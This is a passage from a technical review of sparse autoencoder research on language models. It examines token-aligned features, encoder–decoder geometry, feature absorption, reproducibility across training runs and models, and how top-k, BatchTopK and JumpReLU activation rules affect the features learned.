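|---|---|---|---|---|---|
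| Decoder–unembedding | Gemma 2 2B | 50.4 | 24.0 | 9.9 | 0.971 |
| Decoder–unembedding | Gemma 2 9B | 50.5 | 25.6 | 10.0 | 0.953 |
| Decoder–unembedding | Llama-3.1-8B | 33.4 | 20.8 | 6.9 | 0.971 |
| Encoder–embedding | Gemma 2 2B | 48.8 | 24.7 | 2.7 | 0.720 |
| Encoder–embedding | Gemma 2 9B | 44.9 | 25.2 | 4.5 | 0.905 |
| Encoder–embedding | Llama-3.1-8B | 12.5 | 8.9 | 3.2 | 0.785 |

The pattern across layers is very stable for decoder directions and less stable for encoder directions. The percentages are not comparable between models because, to pass the embedding test, a decoder direction's top tokens need an average cosine of 0.33 in Gemma 2 9B but only 0.09 in Llama, so similar pass rates don't mean that the two models have similar numbers of equally coherent features.

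For encoder directions, the entropy test hardly measures whether one token dominates. The thresholds for the two Gemma models are 4.6048 and 4.6050, and the highest possible entropy is 4.6052, so a feature can pass with almost equal probabilities for all 100 tokens. This close to the maximum, the test mostly ranks features by how much their top scores vary, which depends partly on the length of the encoder direction. Rescaling every encoder direction to the same length would remove the effect of length.

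The language-model judge's agreement with the tests averaged a kappa of 0.83 and was similar across all six combinations of model and projection (0.80 to 0.87). In each layer, it judged 1,000 features that clearly passed the tests and 1,000 that clearly failed. The type of disagreement varied by projection. For encoder directions in Llama, the judge rejected 20 per cent of the passing features but accepted only 0.5 per cent of the failing ones. For decoder directions in Gemma 2 9B, it accepted 14 per cent of the failing features, so a feature can fail all three tests and still have related top tokens.

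The judge assesses only whether the tokens belong together. Liu and Deng didn't check whether the tokens on an encoder direction's list activate the feature. Running a few sentences containing those tokens through the model would test the claim that early Llama features recognise them.

### Features that steer attention

About three-quarters of the decoder directions in Gemma 2 fail at least one token test, even at the median thresholds. A feature can also have an effect through the next attention layer, and Liu and Deng examined this for all features, token-coherent or not.

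At every position, each head in an attention layer computes a query and a key from the residual stream. The head compares the query with the keys of that position and earlier ones, and a softmax converts the results into attention weights, which determine how much information the head takes from each position. By adding its decoder direction to the residual stream, a feature can change its position's query, which affects where the head attends from that position, or its key, which affects how much attention the position receives from later ones.

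Liu and Deng normalised each decoder direction and multiplied it by a head's query and key matrices, to get a query vector $q_i$ and a key vector $k_i$ for each feature. The score between feature $i$ as query and feature $j$ as key is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of dimensions in the head. A softmax over all $j$ then simulates a competition among the whole dictionary. A feature is a query specialist if, in at least one head, it gives more than 95 per cent of its attention to ten features. It is a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten features that attend to it most give it an average of more than 25 per cent.

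By these criteria, 54 per cent of features in Gemma 2 9B, 40 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 10 per cent in Llama are query specialists. Key hubs make up 6, 3 and 1 per cent respectively. These figures probably overstate how focused attention is in practice. Normalising a single decoder direction scales it up to the size of a whole residual stream vector, which widens the gaps between scores. In real text, each position also has many active features, and the head spreads its attention over positions, not over 16,384 features.

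The number of specialists in the Gemma models rises and falls every two layers, matching the way their layers alternate between attending to nearby positions and attending to the whole text. Llama doesn't have this pattern. Liu and Deng also found that average scores peak in Gemma's middle layers, but we can infer little about attention from this, because adding a constant to all of a query's scores leaves its attention unchanged. They make this point to explain why Llama's averages are negative, but it applies equally to Gemma's positive peak.

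To test the predicted roles, the researchers set one feature's activation to zero, measured the change in the head where its role was strongest, and repeated this for a control feature active at the same position. Query specialists changed the attention pattern more than their controls did in 93 to 100 per cent of pairs, typically by a factor of about 100. Key hubs had a larger effect than their controls in 88 to 98 per cent of pairs, with median ratios of 9 to 37. The absolute effect of a hub was small, with a median of at most about 0.3 percentage points of attention per later position.

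The controls make these ratios hard to interpret. Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the decoder directions, but removing a feature changes the residual stream by that length times the activation. They tested each specialist where its own activation peaked, while the control only had to be active there. For query specialists, they measured the KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of the change when the change is small. A specialist with ten times the control's activation could therefore produce a ratio of 100 even if both directions were equally important to the head. Controls with matching activations would separate the effect of the direction from the effect of the activation.

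Only some of the features that steer attention match a token. In most layers of both Gemma models, features that fail the token tests have higher attention scores on average than token-coherent ones, though the two groups overlap substantially. The same is true of Llama's later layers. In its early layers, features that recognise input tokens can score higher. Liu and Deng suggest this is because encoding incoming tokens for later use requires a lot of attention at the start of the model.

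## How far directions are tied or shared

A decoder direction that matches a token embedding describes only half of a feature, because a separate encoder direction determines when the feature is active. The decoder direction may also overlap with those of other features, and a second SAE trained on the same activations may have no equivalent direction.

### The angle between encoder and decoder

Tying the encoder and decoder directions worked for Cunningham and colleagues on the residual stream but reduced performance on MLP activations. Bricken and colleagues, who worked on MLP activations, left them untied, and three of their features show how this reduces interference. The three features are active on different kinds of base64 strings (binary data written as text). Their decoder directions are similar, but their encoder directions are further apart, which helps distinguish the strings.

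Bricken and colleagues also argue that an encoder not tied to the decoder is better at choosing which features to activate. Finding the best sparse combination of given directions is hard, and an SAE has to approximate in one step what other methods solve in many. The forum post *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* suggests that the extra freedom may instead lead the SAE to exploit its nonlinear activation rule, when the aim was to find linear features.

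In trained SAEs, the two directions are related but far from identical. Nanda, who replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model, found a median cosine of 0.5 (60 degrees). Liu and Deng report an average of about 0.8 (37 degrees) for Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 9B, but only about 0.55 (57 degrees) in early layers. Llama Scope's averages are well below Gemma Scope's at every depth.

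A feature's encoder and decoder directions can differ, so a match between its decoder direction and a token doesn't by itself establish that the token activates the feature. Suppose the decoder direction has a cosine of 0.67 with the embedding of "Paris" and 0.55 with the encoder direction. The encoder direction's cosine with "Paris" could then be anything from −0.25 to 0.99. This uncertainty is greatest in early layers, where token features are most common.

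Nanda also found that more than half of the features in the replication were active on fewer than one in 10,000 tokens. Almost all of these rare features had the same encoder direction but different decoder directions, and on one input 95 per cent of them were active together. Naming each feature by the token nearest its decoder direction would give them many different names, even though they respond to much the same inputs.

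### Aligned training

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, compare the two directions by their inner product, which they call the alignment score:

$$a_i = e_i \cdot d_i$$

Ignoring biases, if an activation is $s d_i$, the feature responds with strength $a_i s$, so it reconstructs its own direction at the right strength only if $a_i = 1$. In SAEs for Pythia 70M, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the scores form two peaks, with many features near 1 and a substantial group near 0. A feature with a score near 0 responds to one direction and adds an almost perpendicular one to the reconstruction.

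Brzozowski and Chung conjecture that the low-scoring features are artefacts of training. In an SAE for one MLP layer of a Pythia model, the score correlates at 0.65 with how closely a larger SAE reproduces the feature, and at 0.32 with the quality of automatic explanations. The latter correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, so the score is a poor guide to whether a particular feature is interpretable.

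Their remedy is to build the right score into the SAE. Training adjusts a free vector $g_i$ for each feature, and the encoder direction is

$$e_i = g_i + \frac{1 - g_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\, d_i$$

Taking the inner product of both sides with $d_i$ gives 1, whatever the values of $g_i$ and $d_i$. The formula moves $g_i$ along the decoder direction until it reaches the plane of vectors whose inner product with $d_i$ is 1.

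This constraint is much weaker than tying. It makes the cosine between the two directions $1/(\lVert e_i \rVert \lVert d_i \rVert)$, so a long encoder direction can still point well away from the decoder direction. The earlier two-dimensional example, with a decoder direction of (1, 0) and an encoder direction of (1, −4/3), has a score of 1 but a cosine of only 0.6. Aligned training therefore still allows encoder directions that avoid interference from similar features.

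Brzozowski and Chung tested the method on ReLU, top-k and BatchTopK SAEs for Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. At the same number of active features, aligned ReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than standard ones at all three dictionary sizes. In a ReLU SAE with 4,000 features, alignment reduced the share of features that are never active from about 20 per cent to almost none. The constraint doesn't guarantee this reduction, because the encoder bias remains free and could still keep a feature inactive. Tied weights also reduced the number of inactive features, but they made reconstruction worse.

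The results are less uniform on a test of whether features separate two correlated concepts, such as profession and gender. On Pythia, aligned training did better throughout. On Gemma, standard training was slightly better up to about 110 active features, and aligned training was better above that. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more as the SAE has to be more selective, but their data indicate the opposite, since an SAE with more active features is less selective.

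### Opposing pairs

Two features can also share a line by pointing in opposite directions along it. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, looked for such pairs with the score

$$o_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

which is close to 1 when both cosines are close to −1. Features that are active on more than 30 per cent of tokens mostly score above 0.9. The pattern appears in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and in both top-k and JumpReLU SAEs.

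The likely reason is that feature activations can't be negative. If a quantity in the residual stream varies in both directions along a line, one feature can represent only one side, and the SAE needs a second feature for the other. Sun and colleagues also removed the directions of these frequently active features from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned very few frequently active features, so these features reflect something in the activations and aren't merely a by-product of training.

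Two identical features would also score 1, because both cosines would be positive, but Sun and colleagues report no such pairs. An exact duplicate would add an active feature without improving the reconstruction. Near-duplicates are useful only if different inputs activate them, as with the base64 features, which have similar decoder directions but encoders that distinguish the strings.

Features this frequent can't be single-token features, since even "the" makes up only about 5 per cent of English words. Some are still tied to the vocabulary, but through the spelling of the next token rather than the current one. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, 114 features mainly raise or lower the logits of tokens that share a first letter, and 21 of them are active on more than a tenth of all tokens.

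Cho and colleagues measure clustering by the average pairwise cosine, which barely changes when features form opposing pairs. If 100 features form 50 exactly opposite pairs and are otherwise perpendicular, the average is −0.01, about the same as for random directions.

### How a token feature absorbs a general one

First letters also provide the standard example of feature absorption, from *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024). The paper evaluated Gemma Scope and found features that seemed to track a simple property but did not activate on some tokens that had it. For instance, a feature for words starting with S might not activate on "short" because a separate feature for that token has taken over its role.

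A small model shows why training favours this. Let $s$ and $t$ be perpendicular directions of length one, where $s$ means "starts with S" and $t$ is whatever is specific to "short". The activation is $s + t$ for "short" and simply $s$ for other words that start with S. Both of the following solutions reconstruct every word perfectly:

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S": decoder | $s$ | $s$ |
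| "Starts with S": encoder | $s$ | $s - t$ |
| "short": decoder | $t$ | $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| "short": encoder | $t$ | $\sqrt{2}\,t$ |
| Active features on "short" | both, at 1 | "short" only, at 1.41 |
| Active features on other S words | "starts with S", at 1 | "starts with S", at 1 |

Absorption means one fewer feature is active each time "short" occurs. Common tokens get their own features because that also reduces the number of active features. But anyone who reads the general feature as a detector for words starting with S will be misled, because it doesn't fire on "short" and its top activations don't reveal this exception.

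Absorption can also make a token feature look better aligned. If the embedding of "short" is itself $s + t$, the cosine between the feature's decoder direction and that embedding is 0.71 without absorption and exactly 1 with absorption. An SAE that kept the general property in a separate feature would therefore have a lower nearest-token score, so a high score may partly reflect absorption.

Aligned training doesn't rule this solution out, since all four encoder–decoder pairs in the table have an alignment score of 1. Tying the weights prevents it in a ReLU SAE. With an encoder direction of $s$, the general feature would respond equally to "short" and to every other S word, so no bias could turn it off on "short" alone. Tied weights aren't enough under top-k, because with one active feature allowed, the absorbing "short" feature would reach 1.41 on its token and displace the general feature,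 which reaches only 1.

Pearce suggests ranking text by a feature's decoder direction as well as its encoder direction, and treating a disagreement between the two rankings as a sign of absorption. In the example, the encoder of the absorbing "short" feature gives 0 for other words starting with S, while its decoder gives 0.71, so the decoder ranking would reveal the shared letter.

A disagreement doesn't prove absorption, though. An SAE might also learn the weights in the right-hand column if "short" were a separate feature that merely resembled "starts with S", with the encoders offset to prevent interference. Bricken and colleagues' argument for untied weights and the complaint about absorption can therefore describe the same geometry. The right description depends on whether the language model represents the first letter of "short" separately, and we can't tell that from the SAE's weights.

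### Nested dictionaries and shared parts

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues proposed in 2025, counter absorption by requiring the first features in the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without help from later ones. Training adds up the errors of several nested dictionaries:

$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ uses only the first $m$ features and $m$ takes several values up to the full width. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" feature but not the "short" feature. If the general feature is silent on "short", the small dictionary's squared error is 2. If it is active, the error is only 1. Absorption now has a cost on every "short", and the token feature does best by adding only $t$.

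The protection works only when the two features are in different groups. If both belong to the smallest dictionary, every nested dictionary contains both, and training favors absorption as much as before. Avoiding absorption also requires two active features on "short", which leaves fewer for the rest of the activation.

A different response is to accept that decoder directions combine several things and to take them apart afterwards. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It approximates each direction as a sparse sum of shared parts:

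$$d_i \approx b + \sum_j c_{ij}\, m_j$$

where $b$ is a bias, $m_j$ are the shared parts and $c_{ij}$ their weights. In their example, a feature for Einstein splits into parts for a scientist, Germany and a famous person. The absorbing "short" direction could likewise split into $s$ and $t$, with a weight of 0.71 on each.

This is direct evidence that features can be divided, but the parts may not be the basic units either. If most of the decoder directions that contain one part also contain another, the meta-SAE's training favors merging the two, because that uses fewer active features.

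### From one layer to the next

The residual stream carries information forward, so one might expect SAEs on neighbouring layers to have similar decoder directions. The table gives the alignment that Cho and colleagues found between the 50 leading principal directions of neighbouring decoders. The last row gives the approximate value for random subspaces.

| Layers compared | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B |
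|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Later pairs, average | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Random subspaces | 0.22 | 0.13 |

The overlap between neighbouring layers' directions recovers sharply after layer 0 in GPT-2, but not in Gemma 2 2B. Gemma's later values are about three to four times the chance level, so its neighbouring layers share directions, but far fewer of the leading ones than in GPT-2.

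Because the two collections number layers differently, Gemma's first value (0.23) corresponds to GPT-2's second (0.95). Cho and colleagues regard Gemma's low value as confirmation of the shift they found in GPT-2, but GPT-2's low first value reflects the change from raw embeddings to the output of the first block, which Gemma Scope's residual stream SAEs can't show.

When Gemma's features are matched individually between layers 0 and 1, 83 per cent have no counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.3. This falls to 52 per cent between layers 1 and 2, and to less than 5 per cent between later layers. Most later features can have a counterpart even though the leading subspaces overlap only moderately, because a cosine of 0.3 requires just 9 per cent of the squared length to be shared, and 50 principal directions cover a small part of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

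Part of the match may also come from the SAEs' shared initialization. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) that it had started every SAE in Gemma Scope from the same random seed. If corresponding features in two layers each keep a cosine of 0.55 with the same starting direction, their cosine with each other is about 0.3, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen decoders stayed much closer to their random starting directions than a cosine of 0.55 and still reconstructed activations fairly well. Matches between Gemma Scope layers therefore need to be compared with matches between SAEs trained from different seeds.

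Cho and colleagues also report that single-token features persist across layers more strongly than other features, with an average Z-score of 10.7 compared with 4.0. If these scores describe each feature's best match in the next layer, 4.0 is no better than chance, because the largest of 24,576 random cosines is typically about four standard deviations above zero. In that case, single-token features persist to some extent, while the others hardly persist at all.

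Frequently active features persist across more layers. Sun and colleagues compared the subspaces spanned by features that are active on more than 20 per cent of tokens in Gemma 2 2B. Layers 0 to 4 have similar subspaces, layers 10 to 22 share a different one, and the last few layers differ from both. The shared seed may also contribute to this similarity, but it can't easily explain why the similarity stops between these groups.

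### Between training runs

To see how much the starting weights matter, Paulo and Belrose trained two top-k SAEs on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same data in the same order. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other, maximizing the average cosine similarity. They did this once with encoder directions and once with decoder directions. They count a feature as shared if both pairings give it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

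By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. Training more SAEs slowly reduces the share of features without a counterpart. With nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Comparing encoders gives much the same result as comparing decoders. The two cosines are strongly correlated, and when the two comparisons pair a feature with different counterparts, both cosines are usually low. So features without a counterpart tend to differ in what activates them as well as in what they add.

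The activation rule has a larger effect on how many features SAEs share across seeds. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with a penalty on the sum of activations shared more features than top-k SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies found that GPT-2 SAEs shared more than 90 per cent of their features, but those SAEs used ReLU and had smaller dictionaries. Top-k SAEs share fewer features as the dictionary or the number of active features grows, and more with longer training. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason features differ across seeds, partly because longer training makes absorption worse but increases the overlap.

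Features with clear explanations can still be missing from another run. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1, but its cosine with the paired feature in the other SAE was only about 0.1. A feature for adverbs such as "often" had a nearly identical counterpart. On average, features found in more of the SAEs were easier to explain. A dictionary may therefore lack a feature for some token only because of the seed, so the absence is weak evidence about the language model.

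Brzozowski and Chung report that aligned training makes dictionaries more similar across seeds. They attribute this to the encoder having less freedom to rotate, but for Gemma 2 2B the constraint fixes only one of the 2,304 numbers in each encoder direction. Another possible cause is a drop in the number of inactive features. The similarity measure averages each feature's cosine with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, and features that are never active may keep their random starting directions, which have no close neighbour there. Having fewer of these would raise the average even if the active features were no more stable. Computing the measure on active features alone would separate the two effects.

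A whole dictionary can be reproducible even when its features aren't. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) studies autoencoders whose features depend on products of pairs of coordinates. A single matrix describes the whole reconstruction, so one can compare two autoencoders exactly without running any text. Autoencoders trained from different seeds were more than 99 per cent similar, but this measure doesn't depend on how an autoencoder divides the reconstruction among its features. In four dimensions, for example, one can rotate four perpendicular directions so that none has a cosine above 0.5 with any of the originals, although both sets span the same space. The result is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's findings and resembles what Gerasimov and colleagues call reproducible subspaces with unstable features.

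### Between language models

Decoder directions from different language models can't be compared directly, because their residual streams have different coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions. Cho and colleagues therefore compared the text of the features' automatic explanations, and found a close match in Gemma for 24 per cent of GPT-2's single-token features. This shows that SAEs for both models have features with similar descriptions, but it doesn't show whether the models arrange the corresponding directions similarly.

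In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) instead trained one dictionary for four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model keeps its own encoder and decoder, so feature 500 has four encoder directions and four decoder directions. The models share the list of features, and training pushes each feature to be active on the same text in all four.

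Because the models split text into different tokens, Ognev and colleagues cut the text into the shortest stretches that end at a token boundary in every model. They take each model's activation at the end of each stretch. A word that is one token in Llama may be two in OLMo, so a single-token feature in one model can correspond to a feature for a word's last piece in another.

For half of the training steps, all four models choose the active features together. If $z^{(m)}$ holds the feature activations from model $m$, the SAE keeps the features with the $k$ largest values of

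$$\sum_{m=1}^{4} \frac{z^{(m)}}{\lVert z^{(m)} \rVert}$$

Dividing by the length stops the model with the largest activations from dominating the choice of features. In the other steps, one randomly chosen model alone determines which features are selected, which prepares the SAE for use with a single model. The loss also requires each model's feature activations, after rescaling, to reconstruct the activations of the other three.

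When each model's activations alone determined the active features, SharedSAE explained an average of 80.3 per cent of the variance, compared with 83.1 per cent for separate SAEs. When all four models' activations jointly determined the active features, Qwen3's feature activations explained 73.8 per cent of the variance in Llama 3.2, compared with 78.5 per cent for Llama's own. The correlation between corresponding features in different models was 1.8 times as high with SharedSAE as with separate SAEs whose features Ognev and colleagues matched after training.

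Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that the higher correlation is partly a result of training, which rewards agreement between the models, whereas the separate SAEs were not trained to agree. The reconstruction result is stronger evidence, because a common list of features would explain much less variance if the models represented very different things. But all four models received the same text, so they could easily share features that track words even if they processed those words differently. Training a SharedSAE on networks with random weights would show how much of the agreement comes from the text alone.

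## What the top-k limit changes: controlled comparisons

Top-k SAEs share fewer features across seeds than ReLU SAEs do, so the activation rule seems to affect which features an SAE learns as well as how many are active at once. Under top-k, whether a feature is active depends partly on the other features at the same position.

Gao and colleagues introduced top-k SAEs for language models in 2024, adapting the k-sparse autoencoders that Makhzani and Frey proposed in 2013. The top-k limit let them choose the number of active features directly and drop the penalty on activation size, which shrinks all activations towards zero. Their top-k SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs of the same sparsity. They acknowledged that using the same number of features for every token is probably not ideal.

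### One position at k = 2 and k = 4

Suppose an SAE is applied to the residual stream vector at "Manhattan" in a text that begins "Rents in Manhattan". Five features match parts of that vector. Their directions are perpendicular to each other, and each feature has the same encoder and decoder direction, so its activation is the amount of that direction present in the vector.

| Feature | Activation before the limit | k = 2 | k = 4 |
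|---|---|---|---|
| The word "Manhattan" | 6 | active | active |
| Housing costs | 4 | active | active |
| A place after "in" | 2 | 0 | active |
| News report | 1 | 0 | active |
| Start of a sentence | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error that remains | | 5.81 | 0.81 |

The activation has a squared length of 57.81, so the error is about 10 per cent of that at k = 2 and 1.4 per cent at k = 4. The "Manhattan" feature stays active at both values of k because it has the highest activation.

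The top-k limit can also leave a token feature inactive on some occurrences of its token, when the rest of the sentence activates other features more strongly. For example, in a middle layer, a feature for "the" might have an activation of 1.5 where three context features have 5, 3 and 2. The feature for "the" is then inactive at k = 2, even though the word is there, and active at k = 4.

### Where the leftover content goes

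Training can reduce the error at k = 2 without activating another feature, by tilting the directions that survive. Let $t$ be the "Manhattan" direction and $p$ the direction for a place after "in". Suppose $p$ is present with strength 2 at half the occurrences of "Manhattan" and misses the cutoff every time. If the "Manhattan" feature's direction becomes $(t + \varepsilon p)/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$, the average error from these two directions is

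$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(6\varepsilon - 2)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{36\,\varepsilon^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term covers the occurrences after "in" and the second covers the rest. With no tilt, the average is 2. It reaches its minimum, 0.97, at $\varepsilon$ = 0.17, a tilt of about 10 degrees. With this tilt, the feature adds a little of "a place after 'in'" to every "Manhattan", including the one that starts "Manhattan is an island".

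Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, prove a general version of this for SAEs with tied encoder and decoder, no biases and perpendicular true features. If some inputs contain more than k true features, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the squared error. Tilting its directions by a small amount $\varepsilon$ reduces the error in proportion to $\varepsilon$ on inputs where a feature misses the cutoff, and increases it only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$ elsewhere. Training therefore moves away from the correct directions even if it starts from them.

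In the proof, the SAE has exactly as many features as there are true directions. A wider SAE could have a separate feature for "Manhattan" after "in", which would reconstruct both directions while using only one of the k active features. A small k may therefore lead to more token-in-context features as well as tilted directions.

### BatchTopK and JumpReLU

BatchTopK makes features compete across positions too. Suppose a batch consists of the "Manhattan" position and one near the start of another text. At the second position, only two features have positive activations, 3 and 0.5. With k = 2, BatchTopK keeps the four largest activations in the batch, which are 6, 4, 3 and 2. Three of these are at "Manhattan" and one is at the other position. The total squared error is 2.06, compared with 5.81 under top-k.

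In one of the SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues trained, the number of active features ranged from one at some positions to more than 80 at others. Many of the lowest counts came from the marker at the start of a text, where there is little to represent. They set the threshold used after training by averaging the smallest surviving activation over many batches. Whether a feature is active then depends only on its own activation.

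JumpReLU adds a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each active feature instead of limiting how many can be active. In the "Manhattan" example, turning on a feature with activation $a$ reduces the squared error by $a^2$ and adds $\lambda$ to the penalty, so it lowers the total loss if $a^2 > \lambda$. With $\lambda$ = 2, the features with activations of 6, 4 and 2 all meet this condition, however many others are active. Features still affect each other indirectly if their directions overlap, because one removes part of the error that the other would have removed, which reduces the benefit of activating the other.

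JumpReLU's threshold is hard to train because features switch on abruptly, which makes the threshold's gradient zero almost everywhere. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train it with an approximate gradient, computed from activations close to the threshold.

Neither BatchTopK nor JumpReLU is clearly better overall. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better in tests by Bussmann and colleagues, but on Gemma 2 2B it preserved the model's predictions better than JumpReLU only at the lowest k tested, 16. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial data and known features, found the two roughly equal in both reconstruction and feature quality.

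### The effect of k on layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B

Cho and colleagues tested whether a tighter limit makes the language model's output depend more on single-token features. They used SAEs for layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, each with 18,432 features. The JumpReLU SAEs come from chanind's *SAEs for use with the SAELens library* and the top-k SAEs from chanind's *sae-gemma-2-2b-tied-topk*. All have tied encoders and decoders, like the SAE in the worked example. Cho and colleagues set one feature at a time to zero (zero-ablation) and measured the change in the logit of that feature's token.

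| Activation rule | Active features | Mean change in logit | Single-token features tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 25 | −0.152 | 169 |
| Top-k | 50 | −0.094 | 176 |
| Top-k | 75 | −0.060 | 180 |
| Top-k | 100 | −0.036 | 179 |
| JumpReLU | 14 | −0.041 | 175 |
| JumpReLU | 26 | −0.039 | 172 |
| JumpReLU | 95 | −0.043 | 170 |

If the other logits stay the same, a fall of 0.152 in the token's logit reduces its odds by about 14 per cent, and a fall of 0.036 reduces them by about 3.5 per cent. The effect of deletion is about four times as large under top-k as under JumpReLU when around 25 features are active, but nearly the same under both rules when around 100 are active.

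Cho and colleagues attribute the trend to features competing for the k active slots, a competition that JumpReLU lacks. Perhaps a single feature carries most of what the SAE represents about a token at k = 25, while several features share that information at k = 100, so deleting one of them removes less.

Tilted directions are a less likely cause. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also find signs of mixing in JumpReLU SAEs with few active features, so if tilt were the cause, the JumpReLU SAE with 14 active features should show a larger effect too, and it doesn't. Features in the tighter top-k SAEs may instead add longer vectors to the residual stream. These SAEs don't constrain the length of their decoder directions, and Cho and colleagues don't report the effect per unit of change.

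The trend is also less certain than its correlation of 0.98 suggests, because that figure comes from only four group means. Across the 704 individual features, the rank correlation between k and the change in logit is 0.077, so k accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in ranks. The mean can still change fourfold if a few features have very large effects, which seems likely because in Gemma Scope's SAEs for the same model the median change is only −0.0024, while the means are −0.020 in the first quarter of layers and −0.262 in the last. The detector selects a new set of features in each SAE, so the four groups may not cover the same tokens, and the comparison covers only one layer of one model.

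### Two matched comparisons

Matching features by token removes the last difference between groups. Cho and colleagues did this twice, and the results point in opposite directions.

| | BatchTopK and Gemma Scope | Top-k and JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 627 | 142 |
| Where | Gemma 2 2B (473 pairs) and Gemma 3 1B (154) | Gemma 2 2B, layer 1 |
| Features per SAE | 32,768 and 16,384 | 18,432 in both |
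| Mean change in the token's rank | 277.7 and 195.7 | 199.5 and 311.0 |
| p-value | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Larger effect | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |

Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, so the rule with competition has the larger effect in the first comparison but the smaller one in the second. BatchTopK's lead over Gemma Scope is much clearer in the effect on later layers (p = 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸). Cho and colleagues conclude that something in the training besides the activation rule must contribute to the differences between SAE families.

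The conclusion is reasonable, but the first comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the activation rule, because the BatchTopK SAEs also have twice as many features as the Gemma Scope ones and were trained with a different recipe. In layers 0 to 18, the mean change in rank is 323.8 for BatchTopK and 111.9 for Gemma Scope, a much wider gap than over all layers. If those layers supply at least 40% of the pairs, Gemma Scope must have the larger mean in the later layers.

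The pairs also aren't independent. Those from Gemma 2 2B cover only 157 different tokens, and the LaTeX command "operatorname" appears in 13 layers. Two features for the same token may represent different things. For "al" in layer 22, deletion changes the logit by −0.38 under Gemma Scope and −2.72 under BatchTopK, but the Neuronpedia explanation for the first feature is the word "et" and for the second the abbreviation "et al."

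Agreement between the two SAEs also varies with the kind of token. Cho and colleagues counted how many later layers each deletion significantly disturbed. The two SAEs' counts were within two layers of each other for 93 per cent of the pairs for code and mathematics, but for only 29 per cent of the pairs for function words.

The comparison of top-k with JumpReLU controls for width and training much better, but it seems to conflict with the other results from layer 1. Cho and colleagues list k = 25 for its top-k SAE. At that setting, deleting a feature lowered the logit about four times as much as it did under JumpReLU. So on the same layer, top-k features have a larger effect on logits, while JumpReLU features have a larger effect on ranks.

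The choice of measure may account for this. A token the model ranks 50,000th can fall thousands of places after a tiny change in its logit, while a token in first place may not move at all after a much larger change. The mean change in rank therefore gives most weight to tokens the model wasn't going to predict. The matched pairs are also only a subset of the features in each SAE, and Cho and colleagues don't report the change in logit for that subset.

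A third comparison holds the activation rule fixed, since both chanind's SAEs and Gemma Scope include JumpReLU SAEs for layer 1. Deleting a feature does far less damage in Gemma Scope, with a median of 0.51 against 2.06 on a base-2 logarithmic scale. If the scale measures the token's rank, deletion multiplies the rank by about 1.4 in Gemma Scope and by about 4 in chanind's SAE. This is better evidence that training details matter than the two opposing comparisons are. Cho and colleagues suggest that Gemma Scope's unit-length decoder directions make each deletion smaller, but unit length alone wouldn't do this, because a larger activation can offset a shorter direction.

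### Eight SAEs on layer 12

Cho and colleagues also asked whether the activation rule affects how many single-token features an SAE has. They applied their weight-based detector to eight SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one from Gemma Scope and seven from SAEBench. Each has 16,384 features, so the detector's 1 per cent limit is about 164 features.

| SAE | Features selected | Share of all features | Share of the maximum |
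|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, JumpReLU | 158 | 0.96% | 96% |
| JumpReLU | 157 | 0.96% | 96% |
| Top-k | 150 | 0.92% | 91% |
| BatchTopK | 156 | 0.95% | 95% |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 162 | 0.99% | 99% |
| ReLU | 162 | 0.99% | 99% |
| Gated | 63 | 0.38% | 38% |
| P-Anneal | 68 | 0.42% | 41% |

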